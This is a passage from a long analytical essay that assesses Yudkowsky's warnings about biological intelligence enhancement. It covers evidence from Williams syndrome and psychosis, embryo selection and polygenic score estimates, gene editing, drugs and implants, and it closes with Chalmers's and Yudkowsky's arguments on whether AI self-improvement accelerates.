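One of Yudkowsky's two examples of a brain outside its normal range was Williams syndrome, in which a small stretch of one copy of chromosome 7 is missing. He described people with the syndrome as extremely sociable, without the usual childhood fear of strangers, and impaired in most kinds of thinking but not in speech. Deacon thought that frontal signals have too much influence in these people because the back of the cortex is shrunken while the frontal cortex is spared. The frontal signals direct attention to people and words, so those with the syndrome get a great deal of practice with both. Yudkowsky took this as a hint of what might happen to someone with an enlarged frontal cortex.

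His description of the symptoms is partly right. People with the syndrome are unusually sociable and have great trouble with shapes, and their brains are smaller than average, especially toward the back. But most of them start talking late, not early, and their language is good mainly compared with their other abilities.

Deacon's mechanism has held up less well. The missing stretch contains about 26 genes, and researchers have linked some of them to particular symptoms. Mice that lack one of these genes, GTF2I, in some brain cells are unusually sociable. Brain scans show that people with the syndrome react less than others to threatening faces, and that their frontal cortex interacts abnormally with the amygdala, a region that helps detect threats. This looks more like poor frontal regulation than frontal dominance.

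People who have an extra copy of the same stretch provide better evidence for Yudkowsky's premise. They often have speech problems and severe social anxiety. Both too few and too many copies of these genes do harm, as one would expect if evolution had matched their activity to the rest of the brain. However, both conditions alter about 26 genes at once and at random, so they are weak evidence of how often a carefully chosen change to one gene would go wrong.

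Yudkowsky's other example was psychosis. He argued that a chemical imbalance so subtle that researchers were still trying to find it can convince an ordinary student that everyone around him is part of a conspiracy. The leading hypotheses he mentioned were too much dopamine in one place and too little glutamate activity in another. Yudkowsky had once seen a student develop this kind of delusion and had wrongly assumed that it was schizophrenia, but he later learned that drugs, brain tumors and lack of sleep can all produce similar symptoms.

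Both hypotheses still have support. Amphetamine, which releases dopamine, can cause psychosis in healthy people, and so can ketamine, which blocks a type of glutamate receptor. But hundreds of genetic variants contribute to the risk of schizophrenia, and many researchers think the disorder begins during brain development, years before the first symptoms, so it is not just a slight imbalance in an otherwise normal brain.

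Yudkowsky also exaggerated when he wrote that the brain does not tolerate a little too much dopamine. Millions of people take amphetamine for attention disorders, and only a small fraction of them become psychotic. Most brains cope with a moderate disturbance, but a few fail badly, and doctors can't reliably predict which. That is still a serious problem for enhancement, because a healthy person has much less reason than a patient to accept a small risk of psychosis.

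### How the risk builds up

Yudkowsky put the third premise as a series of questions and gave no probabilities. If the first change works, will the second, and the third? Will all four work together? Is the fifth more dangerous because the brain is already so far outside its normal range? Does the sixth fail because the earlier ones have used up the brain's ability to adapt?

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that the first change has a 5% chance of doing serious and permanent damage. In one case the risk stays at 5% for every later change. In the other it rises by five percentage points each time, to 10% for the second change, 15% for the third and so on. The chance of getting through a series undamaged is the product of the chances for each step. For six changes at rising risk, it is

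0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 0.31.

| Changes made | Chance of no damage, constant risk | Chance of no damage, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% |
| 4 | 81% | 58% |
| 6 | 74% | 31% |
| 10 | 60% | 3% |

The total risk depends heavily on how many changes are needed. Making ten changes, each riskier than the last, is close to suicidal, but making one or two is no worse than some treatments that patients already accept. The premise is therefore a good argument against turning a person into a superintelligence step by step, but a weak one against a single moderate improvement.

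The odds also depend on whether a failed change can be reversed. Suppose tests catch nine failures out of ten, and the patient can then undo the change and try another at the same risk. The chance of completing six changes at rising risk goes up from 31% to about 88%. People can stop taking a drug, but they can't easily reverse surgery or a change made to their genes before birth. Yudkowsky answered that some kinds of insanity might take a long time to show, so a short test would miss them.

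### Two ways to become smarter

Yudkowsky wrote that he still favored augmenting humans and only wanted people to stop treating it as easy. He did not call brain enhancement impossible, but he was annoyed by the suggestion that humanity should "just" augment people instead of building AI, as if this would not be "a desperate race against madness".

Yudkowsky preferred a path on which programmers first build an AI that has a clean, modular design and can prove that each change it makes to itself is correct. The AI becomes superintelligent, works out how a person's neurons fit together, and then upgrades the person gradually. Whenever it alters one thing, it also adjusts the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. He compared this with a path on which people modify themselves without fully understanding what they are doing, and hope to become smart enough to do it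 properly before the accumulated damage destroys them.

Yudkowsky thought the human path had a real advantage, because people might succeed on it by trial and error, while the AI path requires extremely exact knowledge. He thought failure would be terrible on either path. A faulty AI would mostly just kill everyone, whereas human upgrading might produce insane gods who keep everyone else in hell forever. He admitted that he was going by his current understanding and had not observed any of this, and he apologized for dismissing such a large question in three paragraphs.

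He also warned that if each upgrade slightly changes a person's emotional balance, their goals may drift too gradually for them to notice. One reader objected that everyone's goals change over a lifetime and that people are usually glad of it, because they judge the change by their new goals. Others replied that someone who lost all empathy might not miss it either, and that few people whose values change in the ordinary way have godlike powers. Another reader had noticed that an antidepressant improved their energy and mood but also made them prone to pointless arguments, a side effect they thought a less introspective person would have missed. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how even a successful treatment can change someone's character in a way that is hard for them to notice.

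Parts of the comparison make sense only for uploads. Yudkowsky imagined people testing a change on a copy of themselves and restoring an earlier backup if it went wrong, but nobody can do that with a living brain. The essay hardly mentions the more moderate enhancements that were possible without uploading.

The AI in the comparison was just as hypothetical. One reader doubted that a system could ever prove a billion changes correct, and cited theorems about the limits of what programs can determine. Yudkowsky answered that those theorems concern arbitrary programs, while engineers can choose programs they understand. The reader then asked the harder question of how anyone could prove that a correct component would be an improvement once it interacted with the rest of the AI and the outside world.

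He had good reason to demand proof. If each of a billion changes had a one-in-a-billion chance of a disastrous error, the chance of avoiding all such errors would be only about 37%. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which come with no such proof. Developers can copy them, test them and restore an earlier version, which is a large advantage over working on a brain, but they can't show in advance that the next version will keep the same goals.

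### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

Yudkowsky mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example of someone who supports enhancement without expecting it to be easy. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed that anyone who recommends an enhancement should first explain why humans did not evolve that way already. They called this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can explain it, the enhancement may well have a hidden cost. They accepted three kinds of answer:

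- *Changed tradeoffs.* The human body suits the life of hunter-gatherers, and conditions have changed. People now have resources that their ancestors lacked, such as reliable food, and face new demands, such as concentrating on abstract material for hours. An ancestor who did that might not have noticed a predator.
- *Value discordance.* Evolution favors whatever leaves more descendants, and people want other things as well. Contraception is the clearest example.
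- *Evolutionary restrictions.* Some useful traits were out of evolution's reach. It could not make silicon chips. It may also be stuck at a local optimum, or not have had enough time.

The human appendix may be stuck in this way. People might be better off without one, and a surgeon can take it out in one step. But natural selection can't remove it by shrinking it gradually, because a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected.

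The role of time is easy to calculate. Suppose a gene raises its carriers' fitness by 0.1% and starts out in one person in 10,000. To reach half the population, its odds have to grow from 1 in 9,999 to even, which takes about ln(9,999)/0.001, or 9,200 generations. That is 230,000 years, longer than most estimates of how long modern humans have existed before they left Africa. With an advantage of 10%, it takes only about 2,300 years. (Bostrom and Sandberg call the mutation recessive, but their figures fit a gene that helps everyone who carries it. A recessive one that started out equally rare would take about a thousand times as long.)

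The three exceptions that Yudkowsky listed in 1996 all fit this scheme. Changes that would have reduced his ancestors' fertility fall under value discordance. A package of changes that help only in combination is a way out of a local optimum. His readiness to give up some abilities for a large gain in another fits changed tradeoffs if that ability is more useful now than it was in prehistory, and value discordance if he values it beyond its contribution to reproductive fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg's additions were mostly practical: new resources, materials that no organism can make, and evolution's lack of time. These matter because an engineer can often use them without understanding the whole brain.

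Bostrom and Sandberg also required more care with each exception. Someone who claims value discordance has to name the effect that would have reduced fitness and be willing to accept it. A brain implant does not qualify as an exception just because evolution could not have made the device. If living tissue could have produced the same mental ability, one still has to explain why it didn't.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), an updated version by Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, sets out what to conclude in each case. A convincing answer removes one reason for pessimism, though the enhancement may still fail for others. If there is no answer, researchers should be very cautious but may go ahead if other evidence supports the enhancement, such as long experience with a treatment. If the likely explanation is that the change would do harm even today, they should expect it to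 fail. Caffeine and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, are uncertain cases because sleep saves energy, which is now plentiful, but also has other functions that nobody fully understands. The paper also mentions the "Doogie" mice, which scientists genetically engineered to have better memories and which turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

Critics have objected that evolution is not a perfect designer. Bostrom and colleagues replied that their method does not assume it is, since its purpose is to find where evolution falls short. Someone who overrates evolution will reject some good enhancements but will have more reason to trust those that pass.

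The test does not settle Yudkowsky's main worry. A larger brain passes the test easily, because food and surgery have removed two of its drawbacks. But enlarging only one region could still upset its balance with the others. Evolutionary reasoning can help researchers choose what to try, but only experiments can show whether the parts still work together.

Yudkowsky wrote that the test might or might not turn out to be a good rule. He applied it to drugs that improve memory by increasing the activity of acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. He asked why the brain doesn't already make more acetylcholine if these drugs have no drawbacks, and suggested that the user might fill up a limited memory or forget something else. When a reader recognized the idea as Algernon's principle, Yudkowsky said that he had invented the phrase "Algernon's Law" in a "wild and reckless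 youth", at about 15. (He was 17 when he published it.) He now preferred to call it a principle, or just to refer people to Bostrom's paper.

### Food, head size, speed and genes

Several readers thought the essay made enhancement look harder than it is. One offered a simple answer to the question about acetylcholine, suggesting that making more of it may have taken too much energy when food was scarce. Bostrom and Sandberg report that the brain accounts for about 2% of body weight but 20% of energy use, and about 60% of energy use in newborns. Another reader agreed that cheap food removes some old constraints but doubted that energy explains every limit. He added that burning more energy may itself do harm, since the by-products seem to contribute to aging.

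One reader made the same point as Finney, that Caesarean sections allow babies to have larger heads, and called this a "freebie". The gain is probably small. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.33. If that correlation is entirely due to larger brains causing higher ability, a brain one standard deviation above average size adds about 5 IQ points.

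Hanson suggested avoiding the problem of balance by changing everything at once. If every part of the brain sped up in the same proportion, the parts should still fit together. He also thought it a good bet to add neurons proportionally everywhere, then experiment with the relative sizes of regions. Evolution had faced limits on the speed and number of the brain's components, so he saw no evolutionary reason to expect such changes to fail.

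For uploads, speeding up the whole brain uniformly is a very good answer to Yudkowsky, since a simulation that runs twice as fast goes through the same steps. But another reader pointed out a difficulty with events outside the brain: people learn by connecting events that happen close together, and to a faster mind the same events seem further apart. An upload could avoid this in a simulated world that runs at its own speed, but not when dealing with the physical world. For a living person, nobody knows how to speed up all the neurons evenly.

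A uniform increase in brain size is hard to define. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, distances within it grow by about 26%, so signals arrive later unless they also travel faster. If the number of neurons also doubles and each keeps the same number of connections, each neuron connects to half as large a share of the others. Keeping that share the same would quadruple the total number of connections. Smaller increases are less of a concern because human development already copes with large differences in size, with healthy adult brains ranging from roughly 1,000 to 1,600 cubic centimeters.

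One reader proposed raising intelligence without changing the brain's design. Statistical studies could identify the combinations of existing genes that usually go with high intelligence, and parents could then have children with more of them. The reader thought this would produce people well above the current average, though not necessarily above the human maximum, and expected that the world would probably change radically as a result.

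Yudkowsky's own account of evolution supports this proposal. In the 2006 chapter, he used the reasoning from his eye example to conclude that complicated machinery has to be the same throughout a species, so individuals differ mainly in small adjustments. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, he wrote, but both have wings. A common variant has also worked in many brains, alongside different combinations of other variants, which is a kind of test that a new piece of machinery has not passed.

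In 2002, Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that as organisms become more complex, evolution gives them more "handles", single genes through which a small mutation can adjust a large system in a coordinated way. In 2009 he wrote that humans have no neat dials that can be turned to a more advanced setting. Both statements can be true if the handles have a limited range and work while the brain is growing, when its parts can still adjust to one another. A child with an unusually favorable mix of common variants may stay within that range. But combining thousands of these variants could produce a brain well beyond any that has ever existed, and Yudkowsky's warning about the difficulty of upgrading a brain would apply again. In 2009 nobody could say how much intelligence could be safely gained within the range, because researchers had not yet reliably identified the variants involved.

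## 2014 to 2026: what genetics and brain technology can deliver

Since 2009 researchers have compared the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. Their rough estimate is that parents using present methods could add a few IQ points per child by choosing among genes that people already carry. All the evidence comes from people whose parents made no such choice, because the first baby selected with a polygenic score was born only in 2020.

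### Thousands of small differences

Twin studies attribute roughly 60% to 80% of the differences in adult intelligence to genes, but no common genetic variant has more than a tiny effect. To calculate a person's polygenic score, researchers multiply the number of copies of each variant the person carries (none, one or two) by the variant's estimated effect, then add up the results.

Adding up the effects of individual variants works because most variants seem to raise or lower intelligence by about the same amount whatever other variants a person has. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found that prediction was linear across the whole range of polygenic scores. People whose scores were three standard deviations above average did one to two standard deviations better on cognitive and educational outcomes as adults.

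In a simplified model, 10,000 variants affect IQ equally, and each has a favorable and an unfavorable form that are equally common. Each person carries two copies of each variant, or 20,000 in total. On average, 10,000 of these are favorable, with a standard deviation of about 71. If the variants together produce a standard deviation of 9 IQ points, each favorable copy adds about 0.13 points.

Algernon's Law covers simple changes with a major benefit, so it largely doesn't apply to variants this weak. If 15 extra IQ points had given our ancestors 5% more surviving children, one favorable copy of such a variant would have given them about 0.04% more. At that rate, natural selection would need about 5,200 generations, or 130,000 years, to raise the favorable form from 10% of copies to 50%, and conditions would probably change in that time. A variant can therefore be helpful, harmless and still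 missing from half the population. A variant may also have a harmful side effect, which would be as hard to detect as its benefit, and thousands of small harms would add up just as the benefits do.

The gains in this model can't keep adding up indefinitely. Someone with 71 extra favorable copies gains 9 points, which is well within the ordinary range, but someone with all 20,000 would gain about 1,270. Nobody has observed a brain anywhere near that, so the larger figure can't be used to predict what such a person would be like. The evidence that the effects add up comes from existing people, and it weakens steadily outside their range.

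### The best of ten embryos

In an IVF cycle, doctors fertilize several eggs, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each embryo from a few cells. The expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score, compared with one picked at random, is

gain = *i* × *r* × *s*.

- *i* is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws beats the average. For ten embryos it is 1.54.
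- *r* is the score's accuracy within families. If one sibling's score is one standard deviation higher than another's, that sibling's intelligence is on average *r* standard deviations higher.
- *s* is the spread among siblings. They have about half the genetic variance of the population, so their scores have 1/√2, or 71%, of its standard deviation. On the IQ scale this is 15 × 0.71, or 10.6 points.

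Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the first well-known estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), before anyone had a useful score. They assumed that the predicted IQs of sibling embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. In the formula, that corresponds to an *r* of 0.71, or a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. They expected selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

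Real scores were much worse. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ among young Greek men, for an *r* of about 0.21. The formula gives

1.54 × 0.21 × 10.6 ≈ 3.4 points.

They also simulated the embryos of 500 couples by shuffling real genomes the way reproduction does. The gain was about 3 points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, a typical number for one IVF cycle.

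Even these figures were slightly too high, because the team assumed that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as its accuracy among unrelated people implies. Part of that accuracy comes from differences between families. Parents provide a home as well as genes, so a variant that is common among well-off, educated parents can predict a child's test results without affecting the child's brain. Siblings share a home, so this advantage disappears when the score is used to compare them.

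### Scores and sales claims in 2025 and 2026

Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, has reported the best results so far. Its paper *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes a genetic score that explains 16.4% of the variation on a short reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the correlation between the score and test results was 0.355, only 12% lower than among unrelated people. At that correlation, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise expected IQ by about 5.8 points compared with choosing one at random.

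The researchers then corrected for noise in the test, which takes only a few minutes and often gives the same person a different result on another day. This noise hides part of the link between genes and ability. After the correction, and with data from American children included, *r* rose to 0.448 and the gain to about 7.3 points. The correction is standard, and it is appropriate for embryos because their genes affect the ability but not the noise. But it assumes that the short test measures the same thing as a full IQ test.

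| Embryos | 2019 score (*r* = 0.21) | Herasight, corrected (*r* = 0.45) | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (*r* = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

A better score helps much more than extra embryos do. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain.

Nobody outside Herasight can fully check its figures, because the company keeps its exact method secret. Other researchers have found a bigger drop in predictive power within families than Herasight did. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* reports that earlier scores explained at most 11% of the variance in intelligence among unrelated people, and its analysis of siblings traced about half of the predictive power to differences between families.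 On those numbers, the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 or 4 points. The disagreement may be partly because Herasight left out studies of how long people stay in school, which depends heavily on family background.

The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculated that selecting from ten embryos could gain at most about 6 IQ points, because comparisons of siblings suggested that even a perfect score built from common variants would explain only 14% of the variation in IQ. The scores then available would have given 3.5 points. The 6-point limit is for measured IQ, which includes test noise. If the tests were as noisy as the UK Biobank's, the same correction for noise would raise the limit to almost 8 points, so Herasight's figure of 7.3 is high but possible. Rare variants, which most scores ignore, could raise the limit further.

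The essay also notes that when a person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the two scores differ by 8 points on average. This comparison helps in judging the size of the gain for one child, but it is a poor argument about a population, because a real gain remains when test noise averages out over many people.

Nucleus Genomics advertises a larger number. Its model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). Infovaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) turned this into a headline about choosing the child with 14 more points. The difference is presumably the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, but a clinic without the test would not deliberately implant the lowest, so the gain should be measured from the average. The best of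 ten beats the average by half the gap, about 7 points. This implies an *r* of 0.44, almost exactly Herasight's corrected figure, so on this reading the claim is roughly in line with the best published result.

According to Infovaticana, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that the field is moving ahead without evidence. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organizations have called the promises premature and reckless.

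### What parents would actually get

Few patients have ten healthy embryos to choose from, and many have only two or three. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, used records from two groups of IVF patients to account for abnormal embryos, losses in freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. With the best polygenic score of 2016, the gain fell from about 3 IQ points in the ideal case to between 0.4 and 0.7, partly because a patient whose best embryo fails to implant has to use the second best. Younger patients would gain more.

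Most parents would also care about other traits. If they gave equal weight to intelligence and one unrelated trait, the gain in each would fall by about 29%, because the embryo that is best on one is rarely best on the other.

The result for any one child remains very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered a case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ, close to the best available now. The selected child's expected IQ is 106, but 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would still be below average. The team also tested selection using data from 28 real families, with almost ten grown children each on average, but had to use height, which the scores predicted much better. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

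Scores predict less well for people without European ancestry, because most participants in the underlying studies had European ancestry. A score mostly uses markers that lie near the variants affecting the trait and are usually inherited with them, but these pairings differ between populations. In Herasight's data, the correlation among African American children was 64% of that among children of European ancestry. If the correlation falls by the same proportion within families, 7.3 points become 4.7. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* adds that a score fitted to one generation may predict less well in the next, because the environment may change before the embryo becomes an adult.

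Selecting for intelligence may bring other traits with it. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the team behind the 2019 study, warns that higher IQ is genetically correlated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. The correlation with autism is about 0.21, on a scale where 1 would mean that the same genes affect both traits in the same way. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* also found the link between siblings. Those with a higher genetic score for autism did slightly better on tests at 16, by about 1.4 IQ points for each standard deviation in the score. Selecting for years of schooling could be worse. *Science fictions* estimates that choosing the best of ten on that basis would multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, for example from 1% to 1.4%.

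Herasight's researchers found mostly good side effects. Siblings with higher scores reported better health and had less heart and metabolic disease, and American children with higher scores showed no more signs of autism than others. Yudkowsky's law would lead one to look for hidden harms of this kind, and so far they are small. One should expect this from embryo selection, because the parents could have had the chosen child anyway, so the method never takes a brain outside the range that human reproduction already produces.

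Embryo selection also contributes little to an intelligence explosion. If every child gained 7 IQ points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise about fourfold, from one in 740 to one in 177, greatly increasing the supply of scientists. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says IVF is unlikely ever to account for more than about 10% of the US population. At 10%, the number of people above 145 would rise by about a third, a generation later.

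### Repeated selection

Larger gains require a stronger method. In *Overview of Strong Human Intelligence Amplification Methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, looked for methods that could produce many people at or beyond the level of the best living problem solvers. His list includes brain emulation, gene editing in adults, transplanted neurons, and high-capacity links between brains. He thought that changing the genes of future children was the most likely to work, though he labeled the numbers in his summary table as made up. His ranking seems right, mainly because genetics is the only item on the list for which natural variation already shows that the changes produce smarter people.

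Making more embryos would increase the gain from selection. If laboratories could turn skin cells into eggs, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos instead of five or ten. With Herasight's score, the formula gives a gain of about 14 points for the best of 500. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay that favors genetic enhancement, concludes that the gain barely increases after about 40 embryos and that bigger gains need a different technique.

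*Iterated embryo selection* describes a technique that Shulman first proposed in 2009. It avoids the flattening by starting again from the winners:

1. Scientists score a batch of embryos and pick the best.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine these to make a new batch of embryos.
4. They repeat the cycle as often as they like, and implant an embryo only at the end.

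Each round reshuffles the favorable variants into new combinations, so the next batch varies around a higher average. A round might take months rather than the decades of a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain of less than 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing one in ten, and less than 130 after ten rounds, again with their optimistic assumption about the score.

Scientists have bred healthy mice from eggs made from stem cells, but by 2025 nobody had reported making a usable human egg this way, let alone repeating the process for several rounds in a row. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* concluded that the method might not be feasible for decades, and noted that laboratory progress in this field follows no trend that forecasters could extrapolate.

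Animal breeding suggests that the gains could be real. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of a 1957 strain alongside a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. Breeders had pushed growth far outside its original range by selecting among existing variants. But fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and breeders had decades to notice such problems in living birds and select against them. With iterated selection, no one could notice such problems until a child was born after ten rounds, so Yudkowsky's warning about brains outside their tested range fully applies here. Stopping after one or two rounds would avoid most of the danger but would also give up most of the gain.

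### Editing genes

Editing changes unfavorable variants directly, so it doesn't rely on an embryo inheriting favorable ones by chance. In the simplified model above, 100 correct edits would add about 13 points.

Embryo selection can use a marker that is inherited along with a variant that affects intelligence, but editing the marker itself would have no effect. Researchers would first have to identify the causal variants, and for most of the genome they haven't. Making many edits is also riskier than making one. If each edit had an independent 1% chance of doing serious damage, only about 37% of embryos would be unharmed after 100 edits.

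Children with edited genes already exist. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that researchers have since used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA and often works better than earlier methods, in human embryos. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates*", notes that they made the changes at the single-cell stage. An edit made later may reach only some of the cells, leaving a child with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Nobody has reported editing a human embryo to raise intelligence, or making anywhere near a hundred edits in one.

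Gene editing can also work after birth. In 2025 doctors treated a baby's potentially fatal genetic disorder with a base editor designed for that patient. The treatment corrected a single gene in the liver, which is easy to reach because it takes up particles from the blood. An enhancement for adults would have to make many different edits in billions of neurons. It might also come too late, since some of the variants probably act while the brain is growing. No one has shown any gain in human intelligence from editing after birth.

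### Drugs and implants

Drugs are the only biological method with controlled trials in healthy adults, and the effects are small. *How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled the trials of three prescription stimulants. Methylphenidate improved performance by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1, while amphetamine had no clear effect. These gains would be 2 or 3 points on the IQ scale, though the trials mostly used narrow tests of memory and attention. The benefit also ends when the drug wears off.

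The same three drugs may worsen performance on harder problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults the drugs or a placebo and asked them to pack a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. People on the drugs spent more time and effort but made poorer choices.

Brain implants have achieved much more, but for patients. In 2023 a team at Stanford University decoded signals from the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, which let her produce 62 words a minute. Normal conversation runs at about 160. The first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink moved a cursor at about 8 bits per second. Both rates are well below the 100 bits per second that Vinge had in mind for stroke patients in 1993.

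A few experiments have tried to improve thinking itself. Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. They recorded the activity that accompanied successful memories, then played back a similar pattern during new tasks, improving recall by about 35%. Memory problems are common in these patients, so the procedure may have partly repaired a deficit. No trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent, and surgeons have little reason to run one while the operation carries a risk of bleeding or infection.

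### Pearce's biological intelligence explosion

David Pearce, whose ideas about abolishing suffering had influenced Yudkowsky in 1996, thinks that biology can produce an intelligence explosion anyway. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) calls human beings "organic robots" that will learn to edit their own source code. He concedes that changing the genes of each new generation would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to produce superintelligence. He proposes a faster route in which adults edit their own genes. Because a genetic change lasts, unlike the effect of a drug, someone who becomes a little smarter can use the gain to design the next edit.

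He answers two objections. The first is that most people could never understand their own genome. He expects easy software to let them edit their genes, as it let them use computers, with only a small elite working on the code itself. The second is that human biology is slow. He thinks specialized AI could simulate an edit many times before anyone tried it. People would then share in the intelligence explosion and drive it, using each improvement in AI to improve themselves. He also argues that digital computers are not conscious and that a full superintelligence would have to be. Even if he is right, this has little bearing on which kind of mind becomes powerful first.

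Pearce's example shows how hard the loop would be to run. A person engineered like the "Doogie" mice might share their sensitivity to pain, so he suggests adding a variant of the gene SCN9A that dulls pain. But people with no working SCN9A feel no pain and often injure themselves badly without noticing, so the second edit needs careful adjustment too. He admits the things to consider "soon snowball". This is the series of changes Yudkowsky described in 2009, in which each change has to work with all the earlier ones.

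Simulation would help only if the model of the brain were accurate enough to reveal such effects, and checking that means testing its predictions on people. Pearce acknowledges that proper long-term trials would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most proposals. He expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves without permission. Some would be hurt, and because everyone would be trying a different combination of edits, the rest would learn little about which edit had helped.

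## 2010 to 2026: does improvement in AI research feed on itself?

Good took it for granted that each gain in ability would produce another. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out what this requires. He reserved "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

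1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said that a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could interrupt any of these steps. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

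To get from AI to AI+, people need to reach the human level by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has the same drawback, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from machine learning, and developers have improved them in both ways.

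Embryo selection does poorly on this test, since choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain. Chalmers agreed that people with enhanced brains might discover further enhancements. But he expected slow neurons and the brain's layout to limit them, and suspected that enhancement that kept a biological core would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

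The step from AI+ to AI++ needs what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought critics would do best to attack this thesis. For example, each gain might be only half as large as the one before, so that progress soon levels off.

But the thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough. Chalmers showed that the argument also works without a single scale of intelligence, for any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. Other abilities then grow to the extent that they correlate with it. He found this more plausible for science than for happiness.

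### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), Yudkowsky asked how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are. He described three possible worlds, using *k* from nuclear physics as a metaphor for the size of the returns:

- *Fizzle* (*k* below 1). An AI that spends *w* units of thought on improving itself gains only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the gain is about 6.908 units, and adding those to the next attempt raises the gain to just 6.915. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one. Genetic enhancement of people disappoints too.
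- *Combustion* (*k* slightly above 1). AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up over years. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- *Explosion* (*k* well above 1). An AI puts its gains back into itself in short cycles, and soon leaves everyone behind.

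He added that about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor appeared late, when the products of split atoms decayed. Without them, *k* would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction depended on the late neutrons and grew slowly enough to control. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but AI research also has fast and slow steps. A team can start using a better algorithm within weeks, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. The loop's speed depends on whether the fast steps can sustain it without the slow ones.

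His evidence for high returns was the same as in 2008. Human evolution had shown no sign of slowing as brains improved, and people had since developed farming, science and computers without redesigning their brains. An AI could use such gains to make its own mind bigger, faster or better organized, so he expected its growth curve to be far steeper than humanity's.

This is a reasonable argument against the fizzle, at least for minds up to the human level. It doesn't show how quickly neural networks become harder to improve once people have found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He wanted everyone in the debate to write down their assumptions as growth curves, so that historical data could rule out some of them.

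### A model with two exponents

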